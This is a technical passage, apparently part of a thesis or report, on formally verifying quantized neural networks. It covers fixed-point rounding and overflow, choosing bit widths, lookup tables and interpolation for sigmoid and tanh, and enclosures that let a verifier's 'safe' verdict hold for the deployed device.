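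### How rounding decides the 2.7 example

At the input (0.749, 0.498), as the background section explained, the two-neuron network must output at least 2.7, and the direction of rounding decides whether it does. After multiplication by 64, the inputs are 47.936 and 31.872. Counted in 64ths, the rest of the computation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Inputs rounded down | Inputs rounded to nearest |
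|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 47 and 31 | 48 and 32 |
| 2x₁ − 3x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + 4x₂ | 171 | 176 |
| Output | 172, or 2.6875 | 176, or 2.75 |

The function `fxp_mult` adds no rounding error here, because the integer product for 3x₂ is 192 · 31 = 5952, which is exactly 93 · 64. Both inputs lie just below a multiple of 1/64, so rounding down changes each by almost 1/64, while rounding to nearest barely changes them.

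The limit in the assertion needs converting too. In 64ths, 2.7 is 172.8. If the program compares integers and converts the limit with the same cast as the inputs, the cast truncates it to 172. The faulty output of 172 then passes, and the verifier reports "safe". The conversion has to round a lower limit up, here to 173, and an upper limit down. Sena and colleagues mention this danger only in a footnote, where they advise extra care in rounding constants.

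The real-valued network meets the previous section's property, an output of at least 2.52 for x₁ from 0.70 to 0.80 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.50, but the same arithmetic in fixed point can violate it. If the program rounds inputs down to 64ths, x₁ can only be one of the eight integers from 44 to 51 and x₂ one of the five from 28 to 32. Testing all 40 pairs takes very little time and finds two failures. The pair (44, 28) gives 160/64 = 2.5, and (44, 29) gives 161/64, or about 2.516. If the program rounds inputs to the nearest 64th, the lowest output is 164/64 = 2.5625 and the property holds.

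Quantization can make verification trivial as well as difficult. Two inputs with six fraction bits have few enough combinations to check every one, but 25 inputs with eight possible values each have about 4 × 10^22 combinations, so a solver is needed.

### Overflow

The function `fit` in the listing handles results outside the range from −512 to 511. It can clamp them or keep their low ten bits:

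```c
fxp_t saturate(int64_t v) {
  return v > TOP ? TOP : v < LOW ? LOW : (fxp_t)v;
}

fxp_t wrap(int64_t v) {
  int64_t r = (v - LOW) % 1024;     /* 1024 = 2^(k+l) */
  return (fxp_t)((r < 0 ? r + 1024 : r) + LOW);
}
```

If a sum is exactly 8, `saturate` returns 7.984375 and `wrap` returns −8. `wrap` computes the remainder explicitly because C does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows. A compiler may optimize as if overflow never happens, and a program that relied on overflow would break the competition rules described earlier.

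Bessa, Ismail and colleagues write in *Verification of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers Using Direct and Delta Forms Realizations* that processors generally either wrap around or saturate on overflow. Sena and colleagues describe two's complement with wrap-around, while the code in the Manchester dissertation saturates after every addition and multiplication. In a classifier, wrap-around can turn the highest score into the lowest, while saturation can make two high scores equal, in which case the dissertation's code for picking a class returns whichever comes first in the array.

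A verifier can also treat overflow as an error in its own right. Abreu and colleagues put an assertion behind every addition and multiplication, which fails if the result lies outside the format. Their example is a simple digital filter, a program that smooths a signal by mixing each new value with the previous output:

y(n) = ½ · y(n−1) + x(n)

ESBMC reports an overflow in ⟨2,4⟩ for inputs between −1 and 1, even though the exact output stays between −2 and 2. If every input is 1, the outputs are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 and then 1.96875, which exceeds the format's maximum value.

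That last result depends on rounding. Half of 1.9375 is 15.5 sixteenths. Rounding this up to 16 makes the next output 2.0, which overflows and wraps around to −2. Rounding it down to 15 makes the next output 1.9375 again, and the filter stays there for as long as the input is 1. A C model with the wrong rounding rule can therefore miss a real overflow or produce a false one.

On a device that wraps around, an overflow partway through a neuron's sum is harmless if the final total fits, as the previous section explained and as Bessa and colleagues also note for controllers. An assertion on every addition would report such overflows as spurious counterexamples, so the check belongs after the last addition. On a device that saturates, however, every partial sum has to fit.

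### Where the functions come from

Fixed-point models of this kind came to neural networks from control engineering. A digital controller reads sensors at regular intervals and computes a correction, for instance to a motor's speed. It multiplies recent values by fixed coefficients and adds the results, much as a neuron does with its inputs.

In 2013, Abreu and colleagues wrote filters as C code with a function that rounded every coefficient, input and result, and gave the code to the model checker ESBMC. Ismail, Bessa and colleagues turned this approach into DSVerifier, a tool for filters and controllers. The user supplies the coefficients and sets `int_bits` and `frac_bits`. DSVerifier computes the smallest and largest numbers the fixed-point format can represent, adds `assume` and `assert` calls, and writes a C file that any model checker with bit-vector support can analyse.

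*Verifying fragility in digital systems with uncertainties* (Chaves, Ismail and colleagues, 2019) extended DSVerifier to controllers in a feedback loop with a machine whose properties the engineer knows only roughly. Sena and colleagues took their fixed-point functions from this version, and so did Song and colleagues. The tool by Song and colleagues sets the fixed-point format through the C preprocessor.

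Sena and colleagues point out that the functions have been validated extensively on digital controllers. This is good evidence against plain coding errors, but weaker evidence about rounding on any particular chip. Rounding also affects controllers and feedforward networks differently. A controller feeds its output back into the next computation, so an error can circulate, whereas in a feedforward network an error passes through each layer once. Abreu and colleagues show an error persisting in their filter when the input is 0. The output should halve at each step towards 0, but from 0.125 it falls to 0.0625 and stays there, because half a quantization step rounds up to a whole one.

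The rounding rule is also uncertain. Abreu and colleagues give the largest rounding error as half a step, which means rounding to nearest. But the violation that Sena and colleagues report in the 2.7 example occurs only with rounding down. Either the later functions round differently or Sena and colleagues computed the example another way, and a user would have to read the source code to find out.

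### Choosing the number of bits

Sena and colleagues pick k large enough that no neuron can overflow. They scale all inputs to the range from 0 to 1 and then add up the absolute values of each neuron's weights. With the bias included, this gives a limit on the weighted sum u:

|u| ≤ |b| + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|

If M is the largest such value in the network, k is the smallest whole number for which 2^(k−1) − 2^(−l) is at least M. Frama-C can supply the bounds instead.

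One of the two small networks identifies iris species from four measurements of the flower. Its largest value is 23.3. Five bits reach only 16 and six reach 32, so k is 6. The largest value in the character-recognition network is 53.9, which requires seven bits, reaching 64, so k is 7.

The formula works for every layer of these networks because sigmoid and tanh outputs always stay between −1 and 1. ReLU outputs have no such limit, so an engineer has to carry the bounds from layer to layer, as in the interval analysis described earlier.

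Bounds from exact arithmetic can fail after rounding. Bessa and colleagues describe a controller whose output should never exceed about 2.30 in absolute value. In the format ⟨3,4⟩, which runs from −4 to 3.9375, it reached −4.0625. Rounding is a likelier cause than the sudden input change they blame, because the bound of 2.30 already covers every input in the permitted range. For a neuron whose inputs lie between −1 and 1, the remedy is to sum the absolute values of the rounded weights and the rounded bias. Rounding never moves a product past a number that the format can represent, so no product can become larger in absolute value than its stored weight.

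Once k is fixed, the fraction gets whatever is left of the word. For the three word lengths that Sena and colleagues use in their tests, this leaves:

| Word length | Iris network, k = 6 | Character network, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | l = 2, step 0.25 | l = 1, step 0.5 |
| 16 bits | l = 10, step about 0.001 | l = 9, step about 0.002 |
| 32 bits | l = 26, step about 0.000000015 | l = 25, step about 0.00000003 |

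In the 8-bit row, the step is 0.5, so a sigmoid neuron in the character network can output only 0, 0.5 or 1, and every weight has to be a multiple of 0.5. The step is this coarse because the whole network uses a single format. The largest weighted sum requires seven integer bits, but an activation between 0 and 1 leaves nearly all of them unused. A device that gave activations their own format could store them with a much smaller step in the same eight bits, but QNNVerifier could not represent such a device.

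How many fraction bits are enough depends on the margin by which the real-valued network meets its property. ReLU(u) is never smaller than u, so the output of the two-neuron network is at least

(2x₁ − 3x₂) + (x₁ + 4x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

Rounding both inputs down lowers 3x₁ + x₂ by less than four steps. The smallest value of this sum in the input box is 2.55, which is 0.03 above the limit. With eight fraction bits, four steps of 1/256 come to about 0.016, so the property is certain to hold. With seven bits, four steps come to about 0.031, which is slightly more than the margin, so this argument no longer proves the property.

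More fraction bits make the verifier's formula longer. A solver that breaks multiplication into operations on single bits needs roughly n² of them to multiply two n-bit numbers, so moving from 8 to 16 bits makes the formula for each multiplication about four times as long. Experiments are needed to determine whether verification time grows by the same factor.

### Programs that use a scale and a zero point

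Many programs on microcontrollers do not use ⟨k,l⟩ at all. Runtimes such as TensorFlow Lite Micro, which execute a stored network on the chip, typically use the scale and offset described in the background section. A real number x becomes an 8-bit integer q, with a scale s and an offset z that engineers call the zero point:

x = s · (q − z)

According to the Manchester dissertation, this conversion is the basis of several industrial methods, including Nvidia's TensorRT. Inputs, weights and outputs each have their own scale, which can be any positive number.

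A neuron in such a program usually works in two stages. If the weights have zero point 0, it first adds up whole products in a 32-bit integer, the accumulator:

A = Σ w_q · (x_q − z_x) + b_q

Here the program stores the bias b as b_q, an integer multiple of s_w · s_x. It then converts the total to the scale of the output, which engineers call requantization, and clamps the result to the 8-bit range:

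y_q = z_y + round(A · s_w · s_x / s_y)

The two-neuron network shows how this differs from `fxp_mult` and `fxp_add`. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, with scale 1/255 and zero point −128. The weights have scale 4/127, so the largest is stored as 127. The neurons' outputs lie between 0 and 5, with scale 1/51 and zero point −128.

1. The inputs 0.749 and 0.498 become 63 and −1. Subtracting the zero point gives 191 and 127.
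2. The weights 2 and −3 become 64 and −95, and the weights 1 and 4 become 32 and 127.
3. The first accumulator is 64 · 191 − 95 · 127 = 159. The second is 32 · 191 + 127 · 127 = 22,241.
4. The requantization factor is (4/127) · (1/255) · 51 = 4/635. It turns the accumulators into 1.002 and 140.1, which round to 1 and 140.
5. The output is 141/51, or about 2.765.

The network meets its 2.7 requirement, and its result differs from those of both versions of the ⟨4,6⟩ program. In ⟨4,6⟩ the weights were exact and only the inputs lost digits, but here the inputs are almost exact and the weight 2 has become 64 · 4/127, or about 2.016.

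No choice of k and l reproduces this computation, because its scales are not powers of two and change from one stage to the next. The program also rounds once per neuron, after the last addition, whereas the function that Sena and colleagues print calls `fxp_mult` for every weight and rounds each product before adding it. Requantization adds another approximation, because integer-only chips must replace a factor such as 4/635 with an integer multiplication and a shift.

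The dissertation uses fixed point instead of this scheme because, it argues, a verifier would take too long to recompute the quantized variables for a whole range of inputs. That may be a fair reason in a study of verification methods, but it does not help an engineer whose device runs the industrial scheme. A "safe" verdict on the ⟨k,l⟩ program would apply to a network with different weights, rounding errors and overflow behaviour from the one on the device.

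The general method could also cover the integer scheme, whose multiplications, additions, shifts and clamps are ordinary C. A programmer could write operational models for them in the style of `fxp_mult`, copying the scales, zero points and rounding rule from the runtime's source code. QNNVerifier does not supply such functions, so an engineer who wants to use its fixed-point model has to deploy a program that computes in ⟨k,l⟩.

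## Replacing sigmoid and tanh by lookup tables

The fixed-point functions of the previous section cover the four arithmetic operations but not the exponential function in sigmoid and tanh, so QNNVerifier reads the values of sigmoid and tanh from lookup tables. The solver then does not have to handle the exponential, but a table returns slightly wrong values for most inputs unless it has an entry for every possible input.

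### Why a solver struggles with the exponential

A bit-precise solver needs every operation expressed as a formula over single bits. Addition and multiplication have such formulas, but no finite sequence of additions and multiplications computes the exponential exactly. A C math library therefore approximates e^x, typically by writing x as n · ln 2 + r with a small remainder r, approximating e^r by a polynomial, and multiplying the result by 2^n.

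A verifier can analyse this library code like any other C, but the resulting formula is very long. A single-precision number has 24 significant bits, so multiplying two unknown numbers takes about 24², or 576, one-bit products, plus the logic for rounding. A polynomial with five multiplications needs nearly 3,000 such products for each sigmoid neuron. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that software verifiers' claimed support for floating-point code does not extend to neural networks.

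A table turns the activation function into an array read, y = T[i]. SMT solvers handle such reads with a theory of arrays, whose main rule is that two reads at the same position return the same value. Once the solver has fixed the index i, y is a known constant and needs no further arithmetic. The solver may still have to consider N cases for a table with N entries. Interval bounds from Frama-C can reduce this number, because a neuron whose weighted sum stays between −1 and 1 can reach only a small part of the table.

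Sena (2021), in *Automated Verification and Refutation of Quantized Neural Networks*, calls lookup tables a well-known method, and signal-processing software has long used them. In a 2022 presentation, Sena and colleagues said that the tables speed up both the network and its verification. That is plausible, but their experiment compares only tables of three resolutions, without including code that computes the exponential, so it does not measure how much time a table saves.

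### Building a table

To build a table for sigmoid, a programmer first picks the interval that it should cover, for example from −20 to 20. Next come the samples, the evenly spaced points at which the programmer evaluates sigmoid in advance. With 1,001 samples, neighbouring points are 40/1000 = 0.04 apart. The program also needs a rule that turns an input into an array index, and a constant to return on each side of the interval:

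```c
static const float T[1001] = { /* T[i] = sigmoid(-20 + 0.04*i) */ };

float sigmoid_table(float u) {
  if (u <= -20.0f) return T[0];
  if (u >=  20.0f) return T[1000];
  int i = (int)((u + 20.0f) * 25.0f + 0.5f);    /* nearest sample */
  return T[i];
}
```

For u = 1.23, the index expression gives 21.23 · 25 + 0.5 = 531.25, and the cast keeps 531. That entry holds sigmoid(1.24), or 0.7756, while the true value of sigmoid(1.23) is 0.7738. A NaN passes both comparisons, and C does not define its conversion to an integer. A program that can produce NaN therefore needs another check before the array read.

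In a fixed-point program the spacing of the samples affects the cost of the index. Samples at multiples of 0.01 require a multiplication by 100 and a division. If the spacing is a power of two, a shift is enough. In the format ⟨6,10⟩, which stores u as the integer X = 1024u, a table that starts at −6 with samples 1/128 apart has the index

i = (X + 6144 + 4) >> 3

Here 6144 represents 6, and the 4 makes the shift round to the nearest sample.

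A table can also cover only half of the interval, because sigmoid(−u) = 1 − sigmoid(u) and tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). For example, the script *generate_lut.py* (2023) in the text-recognition program Tesseract writes 4,096 values each for tanh and sigmoid, at inputs from 0 to just under 16 in steps of 1/256.

### How many entries are enough

Sena and colleagues derive the number of samples from the steepness of the function. A function f has Lipschitz constant λ on an interval if

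|f(u₁) − f(u₂)| ≤ λ · |u₁ − u₂|

for all u₁ and u₂ in it. If f has a slope everywhere, the largest absolute slope will do. Sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25, and tanh has slope 1 there. For an interval of length L and a permitted error ε, a table is large enough if the number of samples N satisfies

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

The N evenly spaced samples include both ends of the interval, so they divide it into N − 1 gaps of length L/(N − 1). If the program replaces an input with the sample at either end of its gap, the input moves by at most L/(N − 1), so the function value changes by at most λL/(N − 1). This is no more than ε exactly when N − 1 ≥ Lλ/ε.

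For an error of 0.01 on the interval from −20 to 20, the rule gives

- sigmoid: 1 + 40 · 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries
- tanh: 1 + 40 · 1/0.01 = 4,001 entries

Tanh can use a narrower interval than sigmoid. Since tanh(u) = 2 · sigmoid(2u) − 1, it levels off twice as fast, and 2,001 entries between −10 and 10 give the same accuracy.

The proof requires the rule for choosing a sample to pick one of the two neighbours, although Sena and colleagues write that the rule can be arbitrary. A program that always returned the first entry would satisfy the condition on N and still be wrong by almost 1.

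Rounding to the nearest sample halves the error. The input then moves by at most half a gap, so the error is at most λL/(2(N − 1)), and the condition becomes

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/(2ε)

For an error of 0.01 on the interval from −20 to 20, this gives 501 entries for sigmoid and 2,001 for tanh. The 1,001-entry sigmoid table has an error of at most 0.005, and its error is close to that at u = 0.02, halfway between two samples on the steepest part of the curve.

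The worked example by Sena and colleagues is inconsistent. They arrive at 1,001 entries, but then suggest rounding the input to three decimal places in networks that use floating point. Between −20 and 20, this rounding needs 40,001 entries, or about 160 kilobytes in single precision instead of 4. The larger table would be within 0.000125 of the true sigmoid, an error 80 times smaller than the target. A program that keeps the 1,001-entry table has to round to multiples of 0.04. Three years later, *Automated Verification and Repair of Quantized Neural Networks* (Song, 2024) repeats both the 1,001 entries and the three decimal places.

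The theorem also allows a function to be split into pieces, each with its own λ and L, which can save many entries. The slope of sigmoid is at most 0.0177 beyond ±4, so by the original rule 30 samples suffice on each side from there to ±20. With the 201 samples needed between −4 and 4, the total is 261 instead of 1,001. The program then needs extra comparisons to find the right piece. An older Arm library for microcontrollers includes a similar split table for 16-bit numbers, with 128 entries for small values and 192 for larger ones.

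### Errors outside the interval

Outside its interval a table returns a constant, and the size rule does not cover this part. Sena and colleagues treat the regions beyond ±20 as two more pieces with λ ≈ 0 and give each a single sample. But these pieces are infinitely long, so no finite N satisfies the formula with any λ above 0. A simpler argument works. Sigmoid keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so if the program returns 1 for every input above R, the error is less than 1 − sigmoid(R). The same reasoning applies to tanh:

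| Program returns the limit beyond | Largest error, sigmoid | Largest error, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| ±6 | 0.00247 | 0.0000123 |
| ±8 | 0.000335 | 0.0000002 |
| ±20 | 0.000000002 | below 10^(−16) |

The error is negligible beyond ±20, but the tables in the experiments by Sena and colleagues cover only −6 to 6. Outside that range, they return 0 or 1 for sigmoid and −1 or 1 for tanh. Weighted sums in the character-recognition network can reach 53.9, well beyond the tables' range. An error of 0.00247 can also grow in the next layer. If a neuron receives several such values with weights whose absolute values add up to 50, its weighted sum can be off by as much as 0.12.

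The error of the whole table is the larger of the errors inside and outside the sampled interval, so adding samples stops helping once the constants used outside it cause the larger error. A loose accuracy target also does not need a wide interval. Sigmoid is within 0.01 of its limits beyond ±4.6, so 116 entries between −4.6 and 4.6, with rounding to the nearest sample, achieve the accuracy for which the original example used 1,001.

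A sigmoid table that returns 0 below −6 and 1 above 6 cannot keep the error within 0.002, however many entries it has. It would have to extend to at least ±ln 499, or about ±6.21.

Most of the experiments by Sena and colleagues use samples 0.01 apart, so using the nearest sample for tanh can give an error of almost 0.005 near 0. Limiting the error to 0.002 requires samples no more than 0.004 apart, so a table covering −6 to 6 needs 3,001 entries instead of 1,201.

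### Table error and the quantization step

Whether an error of 0.002 matters depends on the number format. Sena and colleagues advise making ε much smaller than the quantization step, so that the table does not compromise the verification. Their own tables follow this advice only for the shortest words. The following figures give the largest error of the 1,201-entry tables, measured in quantization steps of the formats from the previous section, before the program rounds the result:

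| Word length | Iris network, tanh | Character network, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | below 0.01 steps | below 0.01 steps |
| 16 bits | about 5 steps | about 1.3 steps |
| 32 bits | about 336,000 steps | about 83,000 steps |

The 8-bit row looks good because the steps are 0.25 and 0.5, both multiples of 0.01. Every possible input between −6 and 6 therefore coincides with a sample, and only the constants used outside that range cause an error. In the 32-bit formats, the table is far coarser than the arithmetic around it, so the array read discards most of the precision in the weighted sum.

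Even a tiny error in the table can matter in a coarse format if the device rounds down. Suppose a neuron in the 8-bit character network has a weighted sum of 6.5. Sigmoid gives 0.9985, and a device that rounds down to a multiple of 0.5 stores this as 0.5. The table returns 1, which needs no rounding, so its error of 0.0015 becomes an error of 0.5 in the neuron's output.

Following the advice in a fine format requires a large table. If ε is a tenth of the format's step and inputs are rounded to the nearest sample between −20 and 20, the size rule gives 200 · 2^l + 1 entries for tanh, where l is the number of fraction bits. With ten fraction bits, that is 204,801 entries, although the format has only 40,961 numbers in the interval. The excess arises because the rule covers every real input, including those the format cannot represent.

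In fixed point, a table with one entry for each number in the format has no sampling error. A table with samples at every second number shifts each input between samples by a whole step. Near 0, this changes tanh by almost a whole step and sigmoid by a quarter of one. The error for tanh can therefore be "much lower" than the step only if the table has an entry for nearly every input near 0. Sena and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they suggest using the format's own quantization function to choose the sample in fixed-point networks, though the decimal tables in their experiments don't do this.

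### One entry for every input

An 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, so a table with 256 entries can reproduce any activation function exactly as the device computes it, including rounding. The verifier still handles only a simple array read, and its verdict no longer depends on approximating the activation function for these neurons.

Several programs for running 8-bit networks already work this way. In the TensorFlow Lite source code from TensorFlow (2017), a function called `PopulateLookupTable` goes through all 256 inputs when the program prepares a network. For each integer q, it does the following:

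1. It computes the real number u = s · (q − z) from the input's scale s and zero point z.
2. It evaluates sigmoid or tanh at u in single precision.
3. It divides the result by the output's scale, rounds to the nearest integer and adds the output's zero point.
4. It clamps the integer to the 8-bit range and stores it.

For sigmoid with signed 8-bit integers, the code requires an output scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* sets the same values for LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite. If the input has scale 1/16 and zero point 0, the integer 20 represents 1.25, and sigmoid(1.25) is 0.7773, or 198.99/256. The function rounds this to 199, adds −128 and stores 71.

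The largest input integer, 127, represents 7.9375, where sigmoid is 0.99964. Multiplying by 256 and rounding gives 256, and adding −128 gives 128, which does not fit, so the function stores 127. This represents 255/256, or about 0.996, which is the largest output any input can produce. A verified model that returns 1 for large inputs therefore uses a value that never occurs on the device.

TensorFlow Lite has a variant for 8-bit inputs that uses fixed-point arithmetic instead of this 256-entry table, and its 16-bit code does not use the table either. An engineer has to find out which version is in the deployed program before copying its behaviour.

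The safest way to copy the table is to read it from the device. TensorFlow Lite fills it by calling the local math library, and exponentials can differ in their last digits between libraries. Rounding to 8 bits removes nearly all such differences, but a value very close to the midpoint between two integers could round either way. The order of the entries also matters, because the code converts q to an unsigned number to get the index, which puts the entry for −1 at position 255.

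Other tools for 8-bit networks also use exact tables. Kunze's *Add 8-bit support to TABLE* added a plain 256-entry table to TOSA, a standard set of operations for neural network chips and compilers. Gustavsson's *TOSA* made the compiler for Arm's Ethos-U chips translate 8-bit sigmoid and tanh into lookup tables. The older Arm library has 256-entry tables for inputs from −8 up to, but not including, 8. With 8-bit inputs, that range corresponds to the format ⟨4,4⟩ in the notation of Sena and colleagues, so their fixed-point functions and an exact table could use the same number format.

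For 16-bit inputs, a complete table has 65,536 entries and takes up 128 kilobytes, which is a large part of a microcontroller's memory. Fewer entries are enough if the device rounds to the nearest step, because the function's output then rounds to a constant for inputs far enough from zero. In the 16-bit Iris format, tanh rounds to −1 or 1 well before ±6, so 12,289 entries cover the inputs from −6 to 6. In the 16-bit character format, sigmoid rounds to 0 or 1 before ±7, so 7,169 entries are enough.

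Such tables are small for a desktop computer but may be too large for the solver. Sena and colleagues tried tables with three decimal places, which have 12,001 entries, and many of those runs timed out. A complete table for 32-bit inputs would need more than four billion entries.

### Interpolation

Programs with 16-bit numbers often keep a short table and interpolate. They look up the samples on both sides of the input and follow the straight line between them. If the samples are h apart and the second derivative of f never exceeds M in absolute value, the error is at most

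h² · M/8

At a distance t from the left sample, the line differs from the curve by at most M · t · (h − t)/2, where h is the spacing between samples and M is the largest absolute value of the function's second derivative, about 0.096 for sigmoid and 0.770 for tanh. This bound is largest midway between the samples, where it equals M · h²/8. Halving the spacing therefore divides the bound by four, whereas it only halves the bound for a table that returns the nearest sample. To keep the error within 0.01 between −20 and 20, interpolation needs 45 entries instead of 501 for sigmoid, and 126 instead of 2,001 for tanh.

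TOSA requires an interpolated table for 16-bit inputs. The sigmoid example in its specification on ML Platform has 513 entries from −16 to 16, spaced 1/16 apart. By the formula, the interpolation error is at most 0.000047, compared with 0.0078 when using the nearest sample in the same table without interpolation. Rounding the stored values adds at most about 0.000015.

The code printed for this table multiplies sigmoid by 32,768, rounds, and returns the result as a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. For inputs of 11.125 and above, the rounded result is 32,768, so the program has to clamp it. If it kept only the low 16 bits, the table would store −32,768, and a sigmoid value close to 1 would become −1.

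Another design, described in AMD's *Lookup Table Configuration* (2026), stores the slope and offset of one line segment in each table entry. The program computes slope · u + offset using the entry for the segment that contains u. TinyMind's *Activation Function Lookup Tables* describes a library for small microcontrollers that interpolates in 96-entry tables using only integer arithmetic.

Interpolation brings back some of the work that the table was meant to remove, because for every activation the verifier must handle a multiplication of two unknown numbers and the device's rounding of the product. Reading the nearest sample would be easier for the solver, but if the device interpolates, this is not the function it computes. At u = 1/32 in the TOSA table, the nearest sample differs from the interpolated sigmoid value by about 0.0078, or 256 steps of the 16-bit output format.

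## When a verdict on the model holds for the deployed program

If the verified model reads the nearest sample in the lookup table while the device interpolates between samples, the verifier's verdict applies to a different program from the deployed one. Its usefulness then depends on how the two programs' outputs relate. For an input x, let M(x) be the set of outputs that the verified model allows, and D(x) the set of outputs that the deployed program can produce. Each set usually contains a single value, but a model may deliberately allow several.

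For an input x, M(x) is the set of outputs the model allows and D(x) is the set of outputs the device can produce. Provided the verifier has no bug, a "safe" verdict holds for the device if D(x) ⊆ M(x) for every permitted input x, because the verifier has then examined every output the device can produce. A counterexample x holds for the device if M(x) ⊆ D(x), because the device can then produce the output that breaks the property.

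### The same table, a library function or an enclosure

Both conditions hold if the device uses the same table and the same arithmetic as the model. The table is then the deployed network's actual activation function. Its error relative to the exact sigmoid or tanh may affect how well the network classifies, but not whether the proof applies. Sena and colleagues' advice to keep that error far below the quantization step is therefore unnecessary for such a device. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to compile the functions and tables that ESBMC analysed and put them on the chip.

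A compiler can change a program's floating-point results. CPROVER's *Floating Point*, a page of the manual for CBMC, warns that many compilers for 32-bit x86 processors keep intermediate results in a wider format. A compiler may also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once, but CBMC never fuses them. For example, a single-precision ReLU neuron might have a weight and an input that are both 1 + 2^(−12) and a bias of −(1 + 2^(−11)). With separate rounding, the product rounds to 1 + 2^(−11) and the neuron outputs 0. With the fused operation, the neuron outputs 2^(−24), so it is active. A compiler has much less freedom to change the results of fixed-point code, because that code consists of integer operations.

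If the device calls a library function for sigmoid or tanh, M(x) and D(x) usually contain slightly different values, and neither verdict carries over automatically. An engineer can check a counterexample by running it, but can't check a "safe" verdict that way. Sena and colleagues took the counterexamples they found using lookup tables with two decimal places and ran them on a MATLAB version of the networks without tables. All of them were valid. This is good evidence that the tables did not create those counterexamples, although the test ran on a desktop computer rather than the target device.

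In one of 75 cases with the character-recognition network, Sena and colleagues got a counterexample from a table with samples 0.1 apart and a "safe" verdict from one with samples 0.01 apart. Either the coarse table produced a spurious counterexample or the fine table produced a false "safe" verdict. Running the coarse table's counterexample on the network without tables might have shown which, but they report that check only for the fine table. If the input had caused a violation, the "safe" verdict would have been false for the network without tables. If it had not, the question would have remained open, because another input might still have caused one.

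An engineer can avoid this uncertainty by replacing the table with an enclosure, lower and upper bounds that always contain the device's value. The model then allows every output between the bounds, so D(x) ⊆ M(x) and a "safe" verdict also holds for the device. Counterexamples may be spurious, because the model also allows outputs the device never produces.

### A false safe verdict from an accurate table

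Take the sigmoid table with samples 0.04 apart, and let the program round each input towards zero to a sample. The program is a single call to sigmoid, and the property is

0 ≤ u < 0.04 ⇒ sigmoid(u) ≤ 0.505

Every permitted input rounds to the sample at 0, so the table returns 0.5 for all of them and the verifier reports "safe". A device that computes sigmoid with its math library returns about 0.5097 for u = 0.039. On that device, all inputs above about 0.02, half of the permitted range, violate the property.

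The table's error stays below 0.01, as the size rule in the previous section guarantees, and the verdict is correct for the program with the table. But the table's output is only 0.005 below the limit, so the exact function's output could be above it, and the verifier's formula does not include this error.

Rounding to the nearest sample would reveal this violation, because the table would then return the value at 0.04, just under 0.51, for inputs above 0.02. But rounding would still miss a violation if the property required sigmoid(u) ≤ 0.502 for inputs from 0 to 0.019. The table would return 0.5 for all of those inputs, while sigmoid(0.019) is about 0.5047.

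A few random tests would reveal either failure, but in a larger network the inputs that trigger one may be so rare that testing misses them. Manino and colleagues similarly warn that when a verifier ignores rounding, a numerical fault can stay hidden until an attacker who understands the arithmetic exploits it.

### Writing the enclosure in C

Sigmoid always rises, so between two neighbouring samples its value lies between the values at those samples. Instead of picking one sample, the model can return an arbitrary number from that range:

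```c
/* LO[i] <= sigmoid((i - 640) / 32.0) <= HI[i],  i = 0 .. 1280 */
static const float LO[1281] = { /* samples, rounded down */ };
static const float HI[1281] = { /* samples, rounded up   */ };

float sigmoid_enclosure(float u) {
  float lo = 0.0f, hi = 1.0f;
  if (u >= 20.0f)       lo = LO[1280];
  else if (u <= -20.0f) hi = HI[0];
  else {
    float t = u * 32.0f;               /* exact               */
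    int i = (int)t;
    if (t < (float)i) i = i - 1;       /* sample to the left  */
    lo = LO[i + 640];
    hi = HI[i + 641];                  /* sample to the right */
  }
  assert(lo <= hi);
  float y = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(y >= lo && y <= hi);
  return y;
}
```

The `assume` statement makes the verifier consider every y from `lo` to `hi` and no others. The assertion before it catches any mistake in the arrays that makes `lo` larger than `hi`, which would leave no y to check. As with the plain table, a program that can produce NaN needs a separate check.

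The samples are 1/32 apart instead of 0.04 because multiplying a binary floating-point number by 32 causes no rounding. The older table's index formula starts with (u + 20) · 25, which can round. For the largest single-precision number below 20, the sum rounds up to 40 and the index becomes 1000, the last entry, which has no neighbour on its right. Near other samples, rounding can select the wrong gap, whose bounds do not contain the true value.

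`LO` and `HI` contain the same samples, rounded in opposite directions. Sigmoid(1/32) is about 0.507812, which single precision cannot represent exactly. If both arrays stored the nearest number, one of the two bounds would be slightly on the wrong side of the true value. In preliminary experiments, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* found unsound results in several leading verifiers and attributed them to rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

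The bounds also have to contain the values that the device's library returns, which are not exactly those of the mathematical sigmoid. According to CPROVER, many compilers don't specify the accuracy of such functions. In single precision, an engineer can test the bounds on every input, since there are only about 4.3 billion bit patterns. This takes about 72 minutes at a million evaluations per second. If some results fall outside the bounds, the engineer can widen the bounds by the largest excess.

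On a fixed-point device, `lo` and `hi` become integers under the device's rounding rule. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the device's rounded result still lies between the rounded bounds. In a coarse format, the bounds are often equal. For example, with six fraction bits and rounding down, sigmoid(0) and sigmoid(1/32) both become 32/64, and the enclosure allows only that value.

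With the floating-point enclosure, the verifier no longer reports the property sigmoid(u) ≤ 0.505 as safe, because the model allows outputs up to 0.5078 for inputs just above 0. The property is false, but the solver's counterexample may still be spurious. For example, the solver may report u = 0.001 with y = 0.507, while the device outputs 0.50025 for that input. An engineer who runs the counterexample and sees no violation therefore cannot conclude that the property holds. The next step is to add samples and verify again. Halving the sample spacing halves the maximum bracket width, which is 0.0078 here.

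Enclosures also don't capture how the outputs of different neurons are related. If two sigmoid neurons receive the same weighted sum, the device gives them the same output, but in the model each call can return a different y. A network that subtracts one output from the other always gets 0 on the device, while the model allows differences up to 0.0078.

### How table error grows from layer to layer

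An enclosure gives the solver one more unknown for every sigmoid neuron. An engineer can instead keep the plain table and require an output margin large enough to cover the table's error.

Let e_l be the largest difference between an output of layer l in the model and the same output in the deployed program. Suppose that both compute weighted sums exactly and differ only in the activation function, which is a table T in the model and a function f on the device. A neuron receives the sum ũ in the model and u on the device. Its outputs then satisfy

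|T(ũ) − f(u)| ≤ |T(ũ) − f(ũ)| + |f(ũ) − f(u)|

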